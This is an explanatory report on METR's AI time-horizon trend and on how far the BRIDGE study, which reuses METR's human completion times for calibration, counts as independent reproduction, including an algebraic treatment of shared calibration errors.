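# When a reproduction of an AI capability trend that reuses the original calibration data counts as independent evidence

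## What the trend measures and what it means to reproduce it

The time horizon measures AI capability in units of human working time. An AI system has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 along with a trend: the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

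Eleven months later, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's figure, and claimed to "independently reproduce" METR's exponential growth. But its statistical method places tasks on a difficulty scale that has no time units, and the study converted that scale into minutes using METR's records of how long people took. Reusing those records guaranteed some of the agreement. How much of the agreement is new evidence for the trend depends on what the two studies have in common. Working that out requires knowing how METR gets its number.

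### How METR builds the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. It starts with 170 tasks from three collections, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The second, HCAST, provides 97 tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. The third, RE-Bench, provides seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One task near the middle of the range takes a person 56 minutes and involves writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples.

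Each task then needs a human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes on it. METR timed professionals on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts at each task. This is an average taken on the logarithmic scale, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks without usable timings, METR used its researchers' estimates. It assigned eight hours to every RE-Bench task, because the people who attempted them had an eight-hour limit and tried to score as high as they could. Human times are therefore a mix of measurements, estimates and time limits, and any error in them affects every later step.

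Next come the AI systems. Kwa and colleagues ran twelve frontier models and four near-frontier ones, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task, and scored every run as a success or a failure. For each system they then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve in a convenient form, which with Roman letters for their Greek ones is

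logit p = a − b · log2(t)

Here t is the human time of a task, p is the probability that the system completes it, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each AI system has its own values of a and b, where a reflects how good the system is overall and b reflects how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithm of t is to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the logit by b.

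The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a system is equally likely to succeed or fail. The odds of success at that length are 1 and the logit is 0, so b · log2(t) = a, and the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). Suppose a system has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, with time in minutes. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. It succeeds about 77% of the time on a 16-minute task and about 23% of the time on a 256-minute task. A successor with a = 4.2 and the same b has a horizon of 128 minutes, which is one doubling.

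Horizons can also be read off at other success rates. The invented system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 minutes, roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The trend was almost equally fast at both thresholds, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

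The last step is to plot each system's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to fit the success curves. So the fitting does not force the points onto a line, and the exponential shape is an observation about the systems.

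METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its measurements, addresses a few common misreadings. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI system usually finishes much sooner. The system also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human time is that of a skilled newcomer, much like a freelance contractor, who lacks the background that someone on the project would have.

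### The seven-month figure and its revision

The original claim rests on about six years of data, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in early 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300 over that period, or nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the frontier systems and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks in the collection happen to be easy for their length, every system's horizon comes out too high together, which moves the line up without making it much steeper.

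In January 2026 METR published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days on the old tasks to 196.5 on the new ones using the same calculation. But METR did not re-run any system from before 2023. The early part of the new series reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

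Over shorter periods the revision made more of a difference.

| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late ones made the trend line steeper. METR attributed this to new tasks that probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The same team, using the same method and mostly the same tasks, got a trend about 20% faster for the period since 2023.

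The longer tasks also have less human timing data. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised set, METR had timed people on five and used estimates for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole set use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures for individual systems are no longer its latest. It also now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

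"METR's doubling time" therefore refers to several numbers, and whether a reproduction matches depends on which one it is compared with. A doubling time of six months looks close to the figure for the period since 2019 but is about twice the figure for the period since 2024. A fair comparison needs to use the same range of release dates, and preferably many of the same systems.

### Difficulty without minutes

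METR's method needs a human completion time for every task, which is expensive to collect. Item response theory can estimate how hard tasks are without these times. It comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of pupils together, using only a table of right and wrong answers. AI systems can take the place of the pupils and tasks the place of the questions, so that the table records which system completed which task.

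In the two-parameter version, which Liu and colleagues use, the probability that a system completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and k is the task's discrimination, which says how sharply the task separates abler systems from weaker ones. (Textbooks write a and b for k and d; the letters here avoid a clash with METR's curve.) When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The difficulty d is a latent difficulty: nobody observes it, and the statistician infers it from the pattern of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest systems complete gets a high d, whether it would take a person ten minutes or ten hours.

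The equation above closely resembles METR's curve. In logit form it is k(θ − d), and METR's is b(a/b − log2 t), so the logarithm of the horizon takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues credit item response theory but note that their difficulty ratings come directly from human timings, while in standard item response theory the ratings are estimated from the test-takers' performance. A smaller difference is that METR fits a separate slope for each AI system, while the two-parameter version has one for each task.

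Learning difficulty from performance produces arbitrary units. For a system with ability 1 and a task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the formula gives a 73% chance of success. If we multiply ability and difficulty by ten, add fifty to each, and divide discrimination by ten, they become 60, 50 and 0.1, and the chance of success is still 73%. Doing this to every system and task changes no predictions, so no amount of performance data can support one set of numbers over the other. The scale is fixed only up to an affine transformation, meaning a stretch and a shift.

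Something outside the table has to fix the scale. Nguyen and Fithian call this step "capability anchoring" and trace the idea to earlier work such as the Lexile Framework, which did it for reading ability. One estimates the latent difficulties, fits a relation between them and a measure people understand, and expresses each system's ability as the value of that measure at which it has a 50% chance of success. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress based on item response theory, skips the anchoring, which lets it combine many benchmarks but means its scores can't be read as hours.

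For time horizons the outside measure is human time. The tasks whose human times are known are the calibration data, and the relation fitted to them is the calibration line:

log2(t) = s · d + c

The slope s is the number of doublings of human time per unit of difficulty, and c sets the starting point. If the ability of the best systems rises by r units a month, their horizon doubles every 1/(r · s) months. For example, with r = 0.1 and s = 1.5, the doubling time is about 6.7 months.

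A team can find r by running AI systems on tasks and looking at release dates, but finding s requires human times. An unanchored analysis can still usefully show that ability has risen steadily or sped up. It cannot yield a doubling time for task length, because stretching the difficulty scale changes r by an arbitrary amount and only s compensates for that change.

### What "reproduce" commits a study to

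Fields differ in how they use "reproduce" and "replicate" (Barba, 2018). Some treat the words as synonyms. Others use "reproducibility" for re-running the original code on the original data and "replicability" for collecting new data, and a third group reverses these definitions.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) tried to settle the terminology, and based its distinction on whether the data are new. In the report, reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, "each of which has obtained its own data". Generalizability means that results hold in other contexts or populations.

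The two kinds of success support different conclusions. If someone re-runs METR's code on METR's data and gets 207 days again, the arithmetic was right. But the re-run provides little evidence that AI systems really progress at that pace, since the same data would produce the same number even if half the human times were wrong.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer science, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and the type of badge depends on whether those people used the original study's artifacts. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, input datasets or raw data. Under the current rules, "Results Reproduced" means that a different team obtained the main results "using, in part, artifacts provided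 by the original authors", in the wording that FSE, a software engineering conference, gives its reviewers. "Results Replicated" means that a different team obtained them without any such artifacts. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two names to match usage in other sciences, so badges on older papers have the opposite meanings.

METR's human times are an input dataset, so they count as an artifact. A later study that runs AI systems on new tasks but sets its time scale with those human times would fall under "Results Reproduced", because that label applies even when a study uses only some of the original authors' materials. The study does not fit neatly into the National Academies' scheme, because it does more than recompute the old result but has not obtained all of its own data.

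"Independently" is harder to defend than "reproduce". ACM's rules describe the second team as an independent group whether or not it uses the original authors' artifacts, but the badge wording uses "independently obtained" only for results obtained without them. An independent group can therefore produce a result that is not independent, so anyone who calls a reproduction independent needs to specify in what respect.

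A loose usage is the most practical here. The original is the first study to report a trend, in this case METR's, and a reproduction is any later study that estimates the same trend, whatever data it uses. Calling a study a reproduction therefore doesn't settle how much it proves. This fits the National Academies' advice that the outcome of a replication may be a matter of degree rather than a pass or a fail.

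### Four things that can be independent

Peng and colleagues (2006), quoted by the National Academies, held that evidence is stronger when several independent investigators confirm it with independent data, analytical methods, laboratories and instruments. For capability trends, the corresponding elements are team, data, method and calibration, and independence in each guards against different mistakes.

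A new team may catch mistakes in the original's code and has less of a stake in the original result. New data, meaning new tasks and new runs of AI systems, protect against quirks of a single task collection, which can shift a doubling time by weeks, as the January 2026 revision showed. A different statistical method may reveal that the success curve has the wrong shape. Separate human times, collected without using the original team's tasks or timings, test whether the original human times were right.

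This report separates the human times, as calibration, from the rest of the data because a team can replace every task and every AI run and still reuse the original scale. Calling this "new data" would be accurate but misleading. In metrology, the science of measurement from which ACM took its definitions, the conditions for reproducibility include different measuring systems as well as different operators and locations. Calibration is part of the measuring system, so a team that reuses it is reusing part of the original system.

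Studies of the METR trend already cover several combinations. Kwa and colleagues repeated their own analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with time estimates from its own annotators. Nguyen and Fithian instead reused METR's public data and recomputed the horizons with more flexible curves.

| Study | Team | Data | Method | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 revision | Same | Partly new | Same | Mostly the same, with 26 human times revised and 73 tasks added |
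| Kwa and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified check | Same | New | Same | New |
| Nguyen and Fithian | New | Same | New | Same |
| Liu and colleagues | New | Partly new | New | Same |

None of the four is new in every column. The check with a fresh calibration came from the original team, and both outside teams kept METR's human times. Agreement between two studies cannot expose an error in something they share, so the reuse shown in the last column limits what the two outside analyses can add about the time scale, however careful they are elsewhere. The entry "partly new" for Liu and colleagues is the least informative in the table because it could mean that the study shares a few tasks with METR or that it takes most of its evidence from METR.

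## Tracing which inputs the reproduction shares with the original

A reader can find which inputs are shared by working backwards from the headline number. BRIDGE derives the horizons behind its trend line from abilities and a calibration line, which in turn come from records of people and AI systems attempting tasks. At each step, the reader needs to know who produced the input and whether a mistake in it would also have affected the original. An input is shared if the second team took it from the first, partly shared if the team mixed the original's material with other material, and new if it came from anywhere else. Public results from a third party count as new if the original trend did not rely on them.

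Records of how the AI systems performed count as shared inputs, because a faulty run can distort both teams' estimates. The systems themselves don't count, since two teams estimating the same trend have to study the same systems.

### How BRIDGE gets from AI results to months

Liu and colleagues start with a large table of AI systems' successes and failures on tasks from five sources. Two of the sources are METR's set of 170 tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software issues that METR used for a side check. The others are MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle; GDPval, a set of work assignments from many occupations; and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from hacking contests. The team ran 17 models on one or more of these benchmarks and took the remaining results from public sources. No system attempted every task, and 51% of the cells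 in the table hold a result.

The BRIDGE team had to decide what counted as success on some benchmarks. For MLE-bench it used three standards: a valid submission, a score above the median, and a medal. GDPval has no automatic scoring, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro grade each piece of work from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success. Gemini had no expert answer to compare the work with, so the team calls the grades a proxy at best. METR had no part in these choices, so any mistakes in them affect only BRIDGE's results.

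The team then fitted the two-parameter model to the whole table at once, estimating a latent difficulty and a discrimination for each task and an ability for each AI system. This step used neither human times nor release dates.

Human times enter at the calibration step, and all of them come from METR's tasks. Liu and colleagues regressed the logarithm of human time on latent difficulty and got an R² of 0.81, so difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time among these tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty goes with about 2.26 times the human time, or 1.18 doublings, which is s in the formula for the calibration line. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench have their own time records, which the team left out of the fit and used to check its predictions.

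To get the trend, the team grouped the AI systems into two-month windows by release date and took the system with the highest ability in each. A system's ability equals the difficulty of a task it has a 50% chance of completing, so the calibration line converts ability directly into a time horizon. The best system in the study has a horizon of roughly two hours, and horizons double about every six months. The calibration line's slope of 1.18 comes from METR's human times. Given that slope, the doubling time implies that the ability of the best systems rose by about 1.7 units a year, and this rise comes from the AI results.

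The closeness of BRIDGE's figure to METR's also depends partly on the direction in which the team ran the regression. BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty, whereas Nguyen and Fithian, in their general recipe for capability anchoring, predict difficulty from human time and then invert the fitted relation. Neither direction is a mistake, but they give the same line only when the correlation is perfect. With an R² of 0.81, the inverted line is steeper by a factor of 1/0.81, or about 1.23, which shortens a six-month doubling time to about five months.

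The 80% horizon is harder to calculate because ability no longer equals difficulty. For an 80% chance of success, k(θ − d) must equal ln 4, about 1.39, so the gap between ability θ and difficulty d depends on the task's discrimination k. The gap is 0.35 units at the discrimination the study reports for METR's tasks (3.92) and 1.26 units at the one for GDPval (1.10). To handle this, the team smoothed success probabilities over 15 tasks at a time and found where the smoothed curve crosses 80%. The study's text gives a doubling time of about six months at this level, while the chart's caption gives about seven. Both are close to METR's 204 days.

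The 80% horizons themselves match less well. In BRIDGE, the latest is about 40 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR's are a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons. This is probably because METR plots each task at its recorded human time, and tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, which flattens the success curve. BRIDGE plots each task at the human time that its difficulty predicts, which removes this variation.

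### The oldest systems have only METR's runs

The study's reuse of METR's human times is easy to spot because it is stated in the calibration step. Its reuse of METR's AI results is less obvious. The study lists which systems have results on which benchmarks, and 14 of them have results on METR's tasks, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Liu and colleagues took all of these results from METR's runs. METR had encouraged such reuse when it announced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), releasing its infrastructure, data and analysis code and asking for replications and extensions.

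A reproduction that reuses METR's runs also inherits METR's decisions about how to run and score the models. Kwa and colleagues used the same scaffold (the program that lets a model issue commands and see their output) for most models, but used different ones for o1 and o1-preview, which seemed to struggle with tools. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the threshold for success. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so they gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on all of them. They report that removing these zeros makes a negligible difference to METR's results.

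A release date can also be a shared input. The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues ran the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. BRIDGE lists GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, METR's substitute for GPT-3.5, and dates GPT-3.5 to early 2022 in its discussion of the 80% trend, which fits METR's dating convention.

Eight of the 14 systems have results only on METR's tasks: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. The early part of BRIDGE's trend therefore comes almost entirely from the same runs of the same tasks as METR's trend, and METR's human times set the scale.

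Agreement on these systems is largely to be expected. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model to METR's data and did not convert the resulting abilities through a curved time scale. After a linear rescaling (a stretch and a shift), the abilities were "almost identical" to METR's horizon estimates. They chose the rescaling to make the comparison, so this is not a prediction of METR's numbers. But it shows that linearly rescaling item response abilities estimated from METR's runs tends to return the horizons METR already had.

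At the recent end of the trend, however, BRIDGE uses AI results that METR's trend does not. BRIDGE has no results on METR's tasks for any AI system released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including o3, even though METR had run it. It estimates the abilities of o3, GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro entirely from the other benchmarks.

This creates a problem of its own, because the oldest and newest systems never attempted the same tasks. The same difficulty arises in education when two groups of pupils sit different exams. Pupils who sat both exams can link them: if they find the questions on one exam harder, the statistician can place the two sets of questions on one scale. In BRIDGE six AI systems have results both on METR's tasks and elsewhere:

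- the November 2023 version of GPT-4
- Claude 3 Opus
- the May 2024 version of GPT-4o
- o1-preview
- the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet

All six have results on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o also has results on Cybench. None has results on MLE-bench or GDPval, so those two benchmarks are linked to METR's scale only indirectly, through newer systems that attempted them along with SWE-bench Verified or Cybench. More than a hundred other entries in the study are coding agents with results on SWE-bench Verified alone. They help rank that benchmark's tasks by difficulty but don't link those tasks to METR's.

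The link assumes that a system has the same ability on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified. This is a strong assumption, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted METR's tasks in METR's scaffold and the software issues in a different one. If the six systems did better on SWE-bench Verified than their performance on METR's tasks would predict, the model would underestimate the difficulty of the software issues, and the newer systems that completed them would get horizons that are too short.

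To test how sensitive the fit is to missing results, the team deleted up to 70% of the results at random and refitted the model. The new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. But deleting results at random leaves each of the six systems with some results on both sides. A better test of the link would be to remove the six systems one at a time and measure how far the newer horizons move.

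### Does the straight line assume the answer?

BRIDGE assumes METR's exponential growth when it argues that the calibration line should be straight. If task length grows exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly over time. BRIDGE also assumes that ability rises linearly over time, so log task length must be a linear function of ability. Since ability equals difficulty at 50% success, log human time must also be a linear function of difficulty.

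METR's exponential trend is a fine reason to try a straight line. But if it were the only reason to believe in the line, using the result to support the trend would be circular, because the study uses the line to convert steadily rising ability into exponentially rising task length.

The fit to METR's tasks removes most of this problem, because it compares the difficulty of each task with how long people took, without using release dates. The fit could have failed. R² would have been near zero if long tasks had been no harder for AI systems than short ones, and a strongly bent relation would have shown up in the plot. The slope of 2.26 comes from the same comparison, and nobody chose it to make the doubling time come out near METR's.

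The evidence that the line is straight is weaker than the evidence for its slope. A high R² shows that a straight line fits well overall, but a line with a bend may fit better. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for bends when they analysed METR's later set of 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. These tasks differ somewhat from BRIDGE's, so the flat stretch may be more or less pronounced in BRIDGE's data.

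Exponential growth in BRIDGE combines two findings. The first, that the ability of the best systems rises steadily with release date, does not depend on human times. The second is that log human time rises in step with difficulty, and all the evidence for this comes from METR's tasks and timings. After the fit, BRIDGE still depends on METR's data but not on its conclusion, so the reproduction is much better than a circular one, but not fully independent.

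### The list of inputs

| Input | Where BRIDGE gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human times that set the scale | METR's tasks only | Shared |
| Tasks behind the calibration line | METR's 170 tasks | Shared |
| AI runs on those tasks, with their scaffolds and success thresholds | METR's runs of 14 systems | Shared |
| Release dates | METR's convention for GPT-3.5, at least; ordinary release dates for newer systems | Partly shared |
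| Shape of the calibration line | Suggested by METR's trend, then fitted to METR's tasks | Partly shared |
| Link between METR's tasks and the rest | Six systems with METR's runs and results elsewhere | Partly shared |
| Difficulty and ability estimates | New statistical method applied to the pooled results | Partly shared |
| Tasks and AI results on the other four benchmarks | Public results and the team's own runs | New |
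| Rule for choosing the best systems | Highest ability in each two-month window | New |
| Human times for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench | The benchmarks' own records, for checking only | New, but not part of the trend |

The inputs do not matter equally, so counting the rows would be a poor way to measure independence. The results on the other four benchmarks make up a large part of the data, but they mostly affect the newer systems. The human times affect every horizon in the study because each horizon depends on the calibration line, and an error in that line's slope would directly change the doubling time.

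The first three rows (METR's human times, tasks and runs) also belong together. A team that calibrates on METR's tasks needs AI results on those tasks to estimate their difficulty. It could produce those results by running new systems on the tasks, which would make the third row new but leave the first two unchanged.

### What the study can claim

In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues still claim to "independently reproduce" METR's results. In the version on their project page, they add that they did so "without human completion time annotations", although the method described on the same page includes calibrating to tasks with known human times. In the study's conclusion, they likewise offer forecasting "without requiring human time annotations".

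"Without human time annotations" is true only of the other benchmarks, such as MLE-bench and GDPval, where the team could estimate how long tasks take without anyone timing people. The trend in hours and months still depends on METR's timings of people. The ICML lay summary is more accurate in saying that the method uses "a small set of tasks with known human completion times" to translate difficulty into human time.

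"Independently" accurately describes the team and, for the most part, the method. It also describes the AI results for systems released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those for most of the older systems or any of the human times. It would be more exact to say that a separate team obtained a similar doubling time with a different statistical method, using METR's human times and a mixture of METR's and other AI results.

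BRIDGE still provides evidence for a narrower but useful claim, that once METR's tasks have set the scale, AI results from other benchmarks can extend the trend. This could easily have failed. Fixing software issues might have had so little in common with METR's tasks that the newer systems landed far from the trend line, or the six linking systems might have been too few to keep the benchmarks on a common scale. But systems that never attempted METR's tasks in the study continued the growth at a similar pace. If this keeps working, researchers can estimate horizons for new systems from existing results, without timing people on every new benchmark.

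The newer systems span too short a period to establish the rate without the older ones. The best system in the study, Claude 4.5 Opus, dates from late 2025, about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is one and a half doublings at a doubling time of six months. The study lists five sources of benchmarks, but Claude 4.5 Opus has results only on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues note that Epoch AI, the organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first instead, and they suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference.

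### Questions for any reproduction

Simpler studies are quick to trace in the same way. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits an item response model to METR's revised data and gets a doubling time of about 4.3 months. It uses METR's runs and human times throughout, so it tests METR's statistics but not its measurements. *weirdml time horizons* applies the approach to a different benchmark, using human times estimated by language models. This avoids METR's timings, but its author warns that nobody knows the actual human times for those tasks, so the estimates could be less accurate than the timings they replace.

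Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for judging whether a time horizon measures what it is supposed to, including whether human times mean the same thing across tasks. The questions below are instead for finding out whether two studies could be wrong for the same reason.

1. Whose human times set the scale, and did anyone measure them, or did an expert or a language model estimate them?
2. Who ran the AI systems? The answer may differ between the oldest and newest parts of the trend.
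3. If different systems attempted different tasks, which systems or tasks connect them, and how far does the trend move without each one?
4. Which decisions came along with the borrowed data, such as success thresholds, assigned scores, substitute models and release dates?
5. Does any step take the original finding as a premise, and if so, did the team later test that step on data that could have contradicted it?
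6. Which part of the trend would remain if the team deleted everything that came from the original study?

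## Working out which errors pass through the shared calibration

Both trends use METR's human times as their scale, so a mistake in those times can become a shared error, one that enters both the original and the reproduction. Its effect on the doubling time depends on how the mistake varies with task length. Some mistakes leave the doubling time unchanged, while others change it by the same proportion in both studies, so the two results still agree even though both are wrong. Simple algebra distinguishes these cases. The worked figures below are illustrative arithmetic that neither team published.

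### A constant factor and a stretch

Suppose that METR's recorded human times relate to the true ones by

recorded time = c · (true time)^g

The factor c multiplies every task's time by the same amount. (This c is not the intercept of the calibration line, which had the same letter.) If c is 1.25 and g is 1, every task takes 20% less time than METR recorded. The exponent g makes the error depend on task length. With c = 1, g = 1.25 and time in minutes, METR would record a one-minute task correctly, a 16-minute task as 32 minutes, and a 256-minute task as 1,024 minutes, four times its true length.

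On the logarithmic scale the relation is a straight line:

log2(recorded) = log2(c) + g · log2(true)

A time horizon is a task length, so the same formula converts it. The term log2(c) adds the same amount to every system's horizon, which moves the trend line up or down without tilting it. The exponent does tilt it. Each time the true horizon doubles, log2(true) rises by 1 and log2(recorded) rises by g. The recorded horizon therefore goes through g doublings for every real one, and

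true doubling time = g · recorded doubling time

If g is 1.25, BRIDGE's six months becomes 7.5 months and METR's seven becomes 8.75. The ratio between the two figures doesn't change, so the studies agree as closely as they did when g was 1.

Stretching the log times by a factor of g would not worsen either team's fit. METR's success curve is logit p = a − b · log2(t), so dividing b by g and adjusting a gives the same probability for every run. BRIDGE's latent difficulties come from successes and failures alone, so they don't change. The slope of its calibration line becomes g times the true slope, but R² stays at 0.81 because stretching one axis of a plot does not change a correlation. The agreement between the studies and the quality of their fits therefore give no information about g.

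Physics has a well-known example of an error that survived repetition in this way. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, based on timing tiny charged oil drops as they fell and rose through the air between two metal plates. To convert these speeds into a charge, he needed the viscosity of air (how strongly it resists things moving through it), which he took from separate measurements. That number was about 0.4% too low. The formula for the charge raises viscosity to the power 3/2, so the charge came out about 0.6% too low, at 1.592 × 10^−19 coulombs instead of 1.602 × 10^−19.

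Millikan repeated the experiment with improvements and in 1917 published the same value, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.1%, but he had used nearly the same figure for the viscosity of air. Around 1930, X-ray experiments gave higher values. Physicists measured X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings, used the wavelengths to find the spacing of atoms in crystals, and calculated from the spacing how many atoms a given mass contains. Electrolysis had already shown how much charge goes with that many atoms, and dividing that charge by the number of atoms gives the charge of a single electron. This method doesn't involve air. New measurements of air's viscosity in the 1930s removed most of the gap between the X-ray values and Millikan's.

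BRIDGE resembles a repeat of Millikan's oil-drop experiment with a new apparatus but the same value for the viscosity of air, because it sets its scale with the original human completion times. A trend calibrated on separately collected human times would be comparable to the X-ray experiments, which measured the electron's charge without relying on that viscosity value.

### Where the human times could be wrong

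Some of METR's choices move every human time by a similar factor and so belong to c. They are differences of definition as much as errors. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that other conventions for human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. Using the ordinary mean of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also says on its current measurements page that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hired were new to the work.

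These choices affect estimates of what an AI system can do today but have little effect on the trend. A factor of 1.25 is about a third of a doubling, so at seven months per doubling it shifts the date at which AI systems reach a given horizon by a little over two months.

A convention affects g when its effect depends on task length. Expertise hardly helps with picking the right file out of four, but it may save hours on a research problem. If so, a more expert group would cut the time for long tasks more than for short ones, and the trend measured in their times would be slower.

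METR's timings are also sparsest for the long tasks. In the revised set, METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. BRIDGE's calibration line uses the original set of 170 tasks, in which people were timed on six of the 14 tasks of that length, by METR's count. Seven of those 14 are the RE-Bench problems, which have an assigned length of eight hours.

Kwa argued that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000. The algebra supports this. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and twice the true times for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true span is then 12.3 doublings, g is 1.08, and a seven-month doubling time becomes about 7.6 months. For g to reach 1.25 over the whole range, METR would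 have to overstate the times for the longest tasks more than sixfold relative to the shortest, which is probably more than the real error.

The same mistake distorts the doubling time more over a shorter range. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out, in an objection Kwa passed on, that most of the longer tasks have no timings. If METR systematically over- or underestimates how long these tasks take, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the human times are right at one hour and twice too long at 16 hours. A recorded rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 would then be four doublings when the true rise was three, so g over this range is 1.33. If that held for every system released since 2024, METR's doubling time of 89 days for the period would become 118 days. This is a worst case, because many of those systems had horizons below an hour. The recent acceleration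 would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

The errors at the long end point in both directions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that most of the longest task lengths are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would push g above 1 near the top of the scale. METR's treatment of failed attempts pushes the other way. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them more than six hours, but METR leaves such attempts out of its averages. Kwa says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but he accepts that counting the failures would increase the measured lengths, and the increase would probably be largest for the tasks that people fail most.

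### Random errors are not always shared

Human times also contain a lot of random error. METR measured how much repeated timings of the same task differ, and how far estimates are from timings on tasks that have both. It calculates that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four timings would reduce the factor for timings to about 1.65.

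METR uses these noisy human times to predict success, while BRIDGE predicts the times from task difficulty. In METR's method, noise makes some hard tasks look too short and some easy tasks look too long, which flattens the success curve. In BRIDGE's regression, random error in the times scatters the points around the line and lowers R², but does not change the slope on average. Independent timing noise can therefore distort METR's horizons without changing BRIDGE's doubling time, so the two results need not share this error even though they use the same records.

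The distortion seems to have been small for most of METR's trend. To estimate it, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is near the top of the range the tasks cover, and removing the noise would lower it by an estimated 25% to 40%. That estimate is very uncertain, and according to the note's summary, the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

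This technique works best for classical error, where the recorded value scatters around the true one, as a stopwatch reading does. In Berkson error, the recorded value is a fixed label and the true values scatter around it. The eight-hour label on every RE-Bench problem is closer to Berkson error. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a different quantity in METR's data, the way an AI system's risk of failure changes during a task. Adding noise shifted the estimate in the same direction under both kinds of error, so the shift could not be used to distinguish them, and under Berkson error the technique overcorrected. The preprint has a single author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, but the distinction between classical and Berkson error is standard.

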